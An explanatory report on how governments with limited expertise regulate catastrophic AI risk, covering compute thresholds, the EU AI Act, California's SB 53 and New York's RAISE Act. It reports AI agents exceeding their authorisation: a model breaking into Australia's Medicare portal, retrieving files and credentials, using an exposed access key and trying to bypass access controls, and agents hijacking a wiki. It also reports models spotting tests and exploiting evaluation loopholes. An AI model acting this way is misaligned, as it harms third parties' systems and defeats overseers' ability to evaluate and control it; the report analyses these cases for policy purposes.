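# How Governments with Limited Technical Expertise Regulate Catastrophic AI Risk

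## What governments need to know to regulate dangerous AI

In recent years, governments have begun to write rules for AI systems that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Lawyers and policymakers call this catastrophic risk, and each law sets its own threshold for it. The officials who write and apply the rules usually know far less about the systems than the companies that build them, an imbalance known as information asymmetry.

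The rules mostly address three dangers described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The first is that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons. AI systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. The second danger, cyberattacks, is better documented. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use AI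 in their operations. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

Most of these rules apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and to their developers, the companies that train them. During training, a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might check whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure,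 and another whether it bypasses a password prompt to get the answer to a question.

### From statute to enforcement

A rule goes through several stages before it changes what a company does, and each stage requires different knowledge. A legislature passes a statute or a president signs an order, an agency turns it into detailed rules or guidance, and technical specialists write standards for testing. Inspectors then check whether companies have complied, and enforcement officials act against those that have not. In practice the stages overlap, and a rule's purpose can shift from one stage to the next, a problem called agency drift.

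To decide which AI systems to cover, legislators need some idea of which ones could do serious harm. They can't measure the harm from a model that doesn't exist yet, so they tend to choose a measurable feature instead. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless there is reason to think otherwise. However, Bengio and colleagues found that recent AI improvements came increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, infers that rules tied to training scale alone will probably be incomplete.

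The agency has to specify what a company must do. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of certain powerful models to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The order assigned the guidance for those tests to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's staff therefore needed to know which tests would reveal a dangerous capability and how much testing a company could reasonably do.

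It is hard for whoever writes the technical standard to tell whether a test measures the danger at all. A model may do badly on a chemistry test because it lacks the knowledge, because the test is poor, or because the testers gave up too early. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared legal texts from the EU, the United States and China with the research of the time. They reported that no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks, and that there was substantial doubt about what the existing ones measured. Not all changes in the field since 2024 have helped. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability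 could go undetected before release.

An inspector mainly needs to know whether a company's report is complete, including whether the company ran other tests with worse results and whether the model in the report is the one customers are using. The inspector may not even know that a model exists. Both the AI Act and the 2023 order required companies to tell the government about certain large models, yet Reuel and colleagues noted that no method existed to verify whether a company was training one. Researchers have proposed chips that would limit or report the number of computations they perform. Without something like this, notification depends heavily on the company's honesty.

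Enforcement requires knowing what the system did in a particular case, whether that broke the law, and whether the company could have prevented it. Much of the evidence will be in the company's logs.

### Three causes of the knowledge gap

An official may lack an answer because nobody has it, because a company keeps it private, or because too few people in government can find or interpret it. These problems have quite different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. People can easily miss this when they describe all three as governments "not understanding AI".

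Unsettled science is the most fundamental of the three problems. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, researchers understand little about how models work internally, and test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". For example, the developers who introduced weapons safeguards in 2025 had full access to their own models and still could not establish whether those models would give a novice meaningful help. A government with every document the company had would have faced the same uncertainty. More research might reduce it, but a disclosure law can't make a company report what it doesn't know.

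A more ordinary problem is that developers keep important facts private, both for commercial reasons and because incidents are embarrassing. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. OpenAI responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but it has some merit, because a duty to report incidents has little effect until someone defines what counts as one.

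The shortage of specialists affects every stage of regulation. Reuel and colleagues argue that governments need more technical expertise to choose priorities, turn them into concrete policies and enforce them. Bengio and colleagues add that the pace of AI development makes it harder for institutions to build that expertise. Hiring would help with the other two causes only indirectly. An engineer in a ministry still can't read a company's private test results, although she may know which ones to ask for.

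### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

Reuel and colleagues warn that poorly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could fail to make products safer while burdening research and favouring the large companies that can best afford to comply. But even a careful scientific review goes out of date quickly. The 2026 report, published in February, covers evidence only up to December 2025. By June, an experimental OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody in the Australian government knew about this unauthorised action. The incident was not loss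 of control in the report's sense, because OpenAI could still stop the model.

Xavier proposes a middle course. Governments would act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, and write rules in advance that impose stricter controls if certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. They would review these arrangements every three or six months. This seems sensible, but Xavier offers no empirical test of it. Conditional rules also work only if someone notices when the conditions are met, so the approach postpones part of the knowledge problem.

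The dilemma also looks less severe when regulators consider why the evidence is missing. Waiting makes some sense if the evidence doesn't exist yet, but if it is already in a company's logs, a regulator gains little by waiting and would do better with the power to demand it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach, for example, happened in June 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the information, then found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's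 public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not learn of this for twelve weeks. The most detailed chronology comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age, in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, arranged as a timeline:

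| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
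| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The Straits Times' report on the 6 October parliamentary hearing in Sydney, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), supports the sequence. It dates the breach to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery to August and the notice to 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

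For a regulator, the content of OpenAI's notice matters at least as much as the delay of about four weeks between discovery and notice, which drew most of the criticism. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September contained much the same assurance. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have known more by then, but the minister's office would not have been able to tell an unfinished review from a misleading one.

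On 24 September the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had used three other government websites as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). But OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls while seeking data from a national health statistics agency.

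Services Australia staff searched the agency's own server logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI admitted. But nobody outside OpenAI could easily repeat the company's wider search. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic told the hearing it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar Australian case. That may well be right, but the committee had only Anthropic's statement to rely on.

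The damage in this case was minor, and the main obstacle was private information. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and the agency's security staff confirmed the vulnerability four days after they first saw the email. A shortage of specialists may help explain why nobody noticed the intrusion in June, though this is unclear from the tabled documents.

### Knowledge, authority and will

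By late September the Australian government knew roughly what had happened, but it had no clear legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Marles said a taskforce would examine "what is the legal situation". The ministerial briefing had described the breach as having no regulatory implications, and the government was still considering whether to require reports of such incidents.

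A government can have either technical knowledge or legal authority without the other. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The EU has the legal power to require evaluations of the riskiest models, including some that researchers could not perform reliably when the AI Act passed.

Regulation also requires political will, which is separate from technical knowledge. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, its reporting requirements lapsed even though officials understood the models as well as before. The Australian government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and some of its security agencies want those companies to train models there so that the state can gain "access and influence" over leading systems. Hosting the companies might narrow the knowledge gap, but it could also make ministers reluctant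 to impose rules that would drive them elsewhere. Mandatory incident reporting may be easier to introduce, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome it.

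## How laws decide which AI systems are covered

Before requiring incident reports, lawmakers must decide which models and companies the requirement covers. Since they can't measure the danger itself, the European Union and California set thresholds for training compute, company revenue, and deaths or dollars of damage. Other approaches include the lists of dangerous organisms that regulators of biological research use, and the classified test of what a model can do that a US presidential order of June 2026 relies on.

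The EU figures below come from two European Commission sources, *Article 51*, an official online text of the AI Act's classification rule, and *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give the Commission's interpretation of the Act. The California figures come from SB 53, a state law of September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law's text in a database of AI legislation.

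| Source of the rule | Test | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Training compute | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Normally a general-purpose AI model |
| AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "high impact capabilities" |
| SB 53 | Training compute | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model |
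| SB 53 | Revenue | More than $500,000,000 in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| SB 53 | Harm | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1,000,000,000 in property damage, from a single incident | Catastrophic risk |

### Training compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before the model exists. It also combines the model's size and the amount of data it learns from into one number, and increasing either tends to make a model more capable. The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable approach at present.

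Both of the higher figures date from 2023. When *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) discussed them, 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, was more computation than any developer had yet used to train a model. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was roughly what the most powerful models of the time had needed. California's legislators chose 10²⁶ in 2025.

The compute thresholds differ in legal force as well as size. California treats any broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. The EU only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the developer can contest this. If the presumption stands, the Act classifies the model as one "with systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, carries even less legal weight. Under the guidelines,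 a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model.

### The calculation

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the standard estimate:

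compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) active parameters and 4 × 10¹³ (40 trillion) training tokens, the result is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly ten times the EU line and 4% below California's.

In many large models, only some of the parameters are active, meaning used, for any one token. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters because it is meant for "dense" models, in which all of them are active. For other designs, a developer can count the operations directly, which is roughly equivalent to using the active parameters. If the model above had 2 × 10¹² parameters in total, someone who used that number by mistake would get 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times too high and well over California's threshold.

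SB 53 also counts compute from any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so about 1.7 trillion more training tokens would make this a frontier model. The EU accepts a compute estimate that is accurate to within 30%, which for this model means anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it includes California's. California's definition has no such margin, so a developer this close to the threshold would need a more accurate estimate than the EU requires.

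Developers also have to use some judgement about which compute to count. Under the guidelines, they should generally include all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

The developer calculates the training compute itself. In the EU, it should estimate the figure before the main training run begins, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice should give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. California has no equivalent notice, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a new model's training compute.

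An official with the parameter and token counts could repeat the multiplication in a minute, but this would only catch arithmetic errors. Comparing the answer with the hardware would be more useful. The guidelines give a second formula for this, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50% utilisation. At those values the model above would need about 54 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for 90 days. If data-centre records showed twice as many chip-hours, the official could ask why, although the answer might be failed experiments that don't count.

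Obtaining those records is harder than doing the calculations. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright. There is no sign that anyone has yet audited a compute estimate.

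### Revenue and harm

Revenue is much easier to check, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. SB 53 uses it to decide which developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

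A company with a lot of investors' money but few customers could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still have less than $500 million in revenue, in which case only the lighter duties would apply. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company that passes $500 million in March would not count as large until the following January. In the law's findings, as given in the AGORA text, the legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law.

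The harm figures in SB 53 determine which risks a covered developer has to manage, not which models the law covers. The harm must come from one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Risks from information that is already publicly available from sources other than AI models don't count.

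Deaths and financial damage are closer than FLOP to what lawmakers care about, and officials could count them fairly easily after a disaster. They are of limited use beforehand. The law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm but gives no probability, so the developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is material. The Medicare portal breach, for example, was arguably a cyberattack without human oversight, but it did far less than a billion dollars of damage. The company would be the first to judge whether the same behaviour could have done that much damage on a hospital network.

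The figures are choices about how much harm is too much. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. No measurement of AI could show which number is better. The AI Act defines systemic risk without a figure, in terms of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This gives regulators more discretion but makes it harder for companies to know where the threshold is.

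### What compute misses

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones. Distillation is a clear example of the first problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. For a small model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model above generated a trillion of those tokens, that would add about 8 × 10²³. The total is still only around a third of the EU threshold, because the Commission's guidelines don't count the 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model.

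Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. "Reasoning" models can get better answers by working on a problem for longer, so two customers may get quite different performance from the same model depending on how much they spend. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this extra computation as a separate way to increase capability that could make training thresholds less useful. It adds that dangerous amounts of such computation might still require large computing clusters, which governments could watch.

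Better algorithms are probably the more serious problem for any fixed compute threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and at the high end in about seven months. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, but the range is too wide to say how quickly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is mainly concerned with whether governments could still halt AI development. Halting it would require far more reliable thresholds than a disclosure law does.

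There is already evidence that more training compute doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-5, the newer flagship, below GPT-4.5, though the finding doesn't mean that GPT-5 falls below either legal threshold.

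A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models as companies buy more chips. A threshold that covered a handful of models in 2023 now covers many more, including some that are no longer close to the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

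### The case for a rough first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Anderljung and Korinek described compute as a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and called thresholds "a first step" that governments would need to keep refining. On this view, regulators use the threshold to identify, early and with little effort, the few companies that deserve a closer look. Someone with more expertise can then correct the mistakes.

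I think it matters a great deal for this defence whether the closer look actually happens.

The AI Act allows case-by-case decisions about models on either side of its threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 has neither procedure, so its coverage depends more heavily on the threshold.

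The EU's second stage also has a weakness. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. But a model that could help someone make a weapon remains just as able to do so when a competitor releases a better one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly answers this concern by suggesting that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools, but less obviously so for biological weapons.

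### Updating the numbers

By December 2026 neither the EU nor California appears to have changed a threshold through the procedures in its law. The EU's main procedure is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend certain details of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 instructs the Commission to use delegated acts to adjust the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. To do this well, the Commission needs people who can follow trends in chips and algorithms and estimate how many models a new threshold would cover. They don't need access to any particular company's model, although better data from companies would help.

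The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵, and no amendment seems to have followed.

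Designation requires a different kind of expertise, because the Commission must justify a decision about one model. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the Act's criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. Officials would also need people who can test the model and defend the results, since the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

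That panel has 60 members, whose remit includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they were still working out the scope of their first projects when they met on 23 November. They had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The report mentions no qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold.

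California gave its officials less power. Each year the state's Department of Technology must review the evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A small staff could probably do much of this work from published research and consultations. But only the legislature can change the definitions, so legislators also have to understand the recommendation and assemble a majority to pass it.

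In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis proposed letting a new state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. An agency could have acted faster than the legislature, though it would have needed its own specialists and would have taken a politically sensitive decision away from elected legislators. Under SB 53, the department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the legislature has probably had no chance to act on any. Even on Barnett's lowest estimate, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by two-thirds between one annual report and the next.

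## Laws that require developers to write their own safety plans

Besides setting a threshold for which companies a law covers, lawmakers have to decide what those companies must do, which is difficult when nobody in government knows which precautions work. California and New York have mostly left that decision to the developers. Both states require large developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it.

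### Rules, principles and plans

Lawmakers usually see a choice between specific rules and broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares a speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol, while a principle might only require systems to be safe and secure. Rules give companies more certainty, and officials can check compliance fairly cheaply. But whoever drafts a rule must already know what good behaviour looks like, and a company may follow the wording without serving the rule's purpose. Lawmakers can write a principle without that knowledge, but the company must then work out what it means, and officials must judge each case separately, which costs more.

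*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or actions. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, requiring the company to identify its own hazards, choose controls and keep records.

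Food safety is one example. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to identify how contamination could occur at each stage of processing, find the points where they can prevent it, set their own limit for each point, and record whether they stayed within it. Schuett and colleagues list "management-based" among several names that scholars use for principle-based regulation, though they note that some scholars see real differences between the two. Management-based regulation differs in at least one practical way for an official with little expertise, who can ask to see the plan.

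Coglianese and Lazer argue that governments should set a performance standard if they can easily measure the harm, and can prescribe a technology if the companies are alike and their methods are stable. They favor requiring companies to write their own plans when the harm is hard to measure and the companies differ or their methods keep changing.

Frontier AI seems to fit that last description, but for a different reason than food. American food regulators had to deal with thousands of very different plants. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, but their methods change so quickly that a prescribed safeguard could soon be obsolete.

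Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. Requirements would become more specific as knowledge improves. The argument depends on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. The most important assumption for governments with limited expertise is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since it is often easier to spot a bad test than to design a good one. But principles are of little use to a regulator that can neither assess practices nor write rules, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

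A regulator with little technical expertise should probably set fixed rules for simple matters, such as reporting deadlines, and require developers to write safety plans where the technical questions are still open. A general principle is enough only if someone, perhaps a court or an outside expert, can judge whether a company has met it.

### The company's incentives

A company won't necessarily make a good plan, or follow it, just because the law requires one. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. *P*₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for planning but not following through. A company that already has a plan will carry it out if

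*M* > −*P*₂

and it will make a plan in the first place if

E(*M*) − *C* > −*P*₁

where E(*M*) is the gain it expects before it has looked into the problem.

In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. E(*M*) is then $100,000, and the company will plan voluntarily if this costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it will discover a hazard and the regulator will force it to spend $2 million on the remedy:

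E(*M*) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

A law that punishes companies only for ignoring the risks they find, and not for failing to plan, can discourage them from looking. Frontier developers may face this temptation, because thorough testing might reveal a dangerous capability and force them to delay a profitable release. The government also has to penalise superficial planning, so someone has to be able to recognise it.

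### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. The law's text, as reproduced by AGORA, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The developer must describe, for example, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of models.

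The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a company must comply with its framework once it has published it, and must review it at least once a year. The company can change the framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

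When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need to list only the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

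A model that a company uses only internally doesn't need a transparency report. This is a significant gap, because the model in the Medicare portal breach was an internal one. Large developers do have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

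Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow, covering death or injury after someone steals or alters model weights or after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts describe a model breaking into someone else's system, not deceiving its developer.

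The whistleblower rules could help bring out facts that a company would rather keep private. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules don't cover disclosures to journalists, so they wouldn't have protected the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki incident.

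Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. If the chance of detection were one in four, the expected penalty for a single violation would be at most $250,000, and a company that cared only about the fine would skip any safeguard that cost more. Multiple violations and bad publicity could make noncompliance considerably more expensive. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would apparently face no fine under it.

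### New York's version

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws differ mainly in what happens after a company has written its plan. The New York figures below come from *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine.

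| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
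| Power to write detailed rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Broad |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the department |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

The new office is probably the most important difference. It can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law, so New York could respond to a weakness in companies' reports without passing another statute. Large developers must pay a share of the office's operating costs. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement identifying their owners and a contact for the state.

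New York's AI safety office sits within a financial regulator that has overseen companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade. That experience is relevant to stolen model weights and cyberattacks. It is less useful for judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon, so the office will presumably have to hire or borrow people who can. California's law is stronger on whistleblowers, whom none of the ten section headings in the amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions.

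### How the bills changed

Both states started with stricter bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to draw on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

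Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put the report's recommendations into law through what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "light-touch approach". According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states.

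New York's legislature passed an initial version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

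Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In a memorandum, she complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced much of it with California's. They also added the new office and the charge that funds it.

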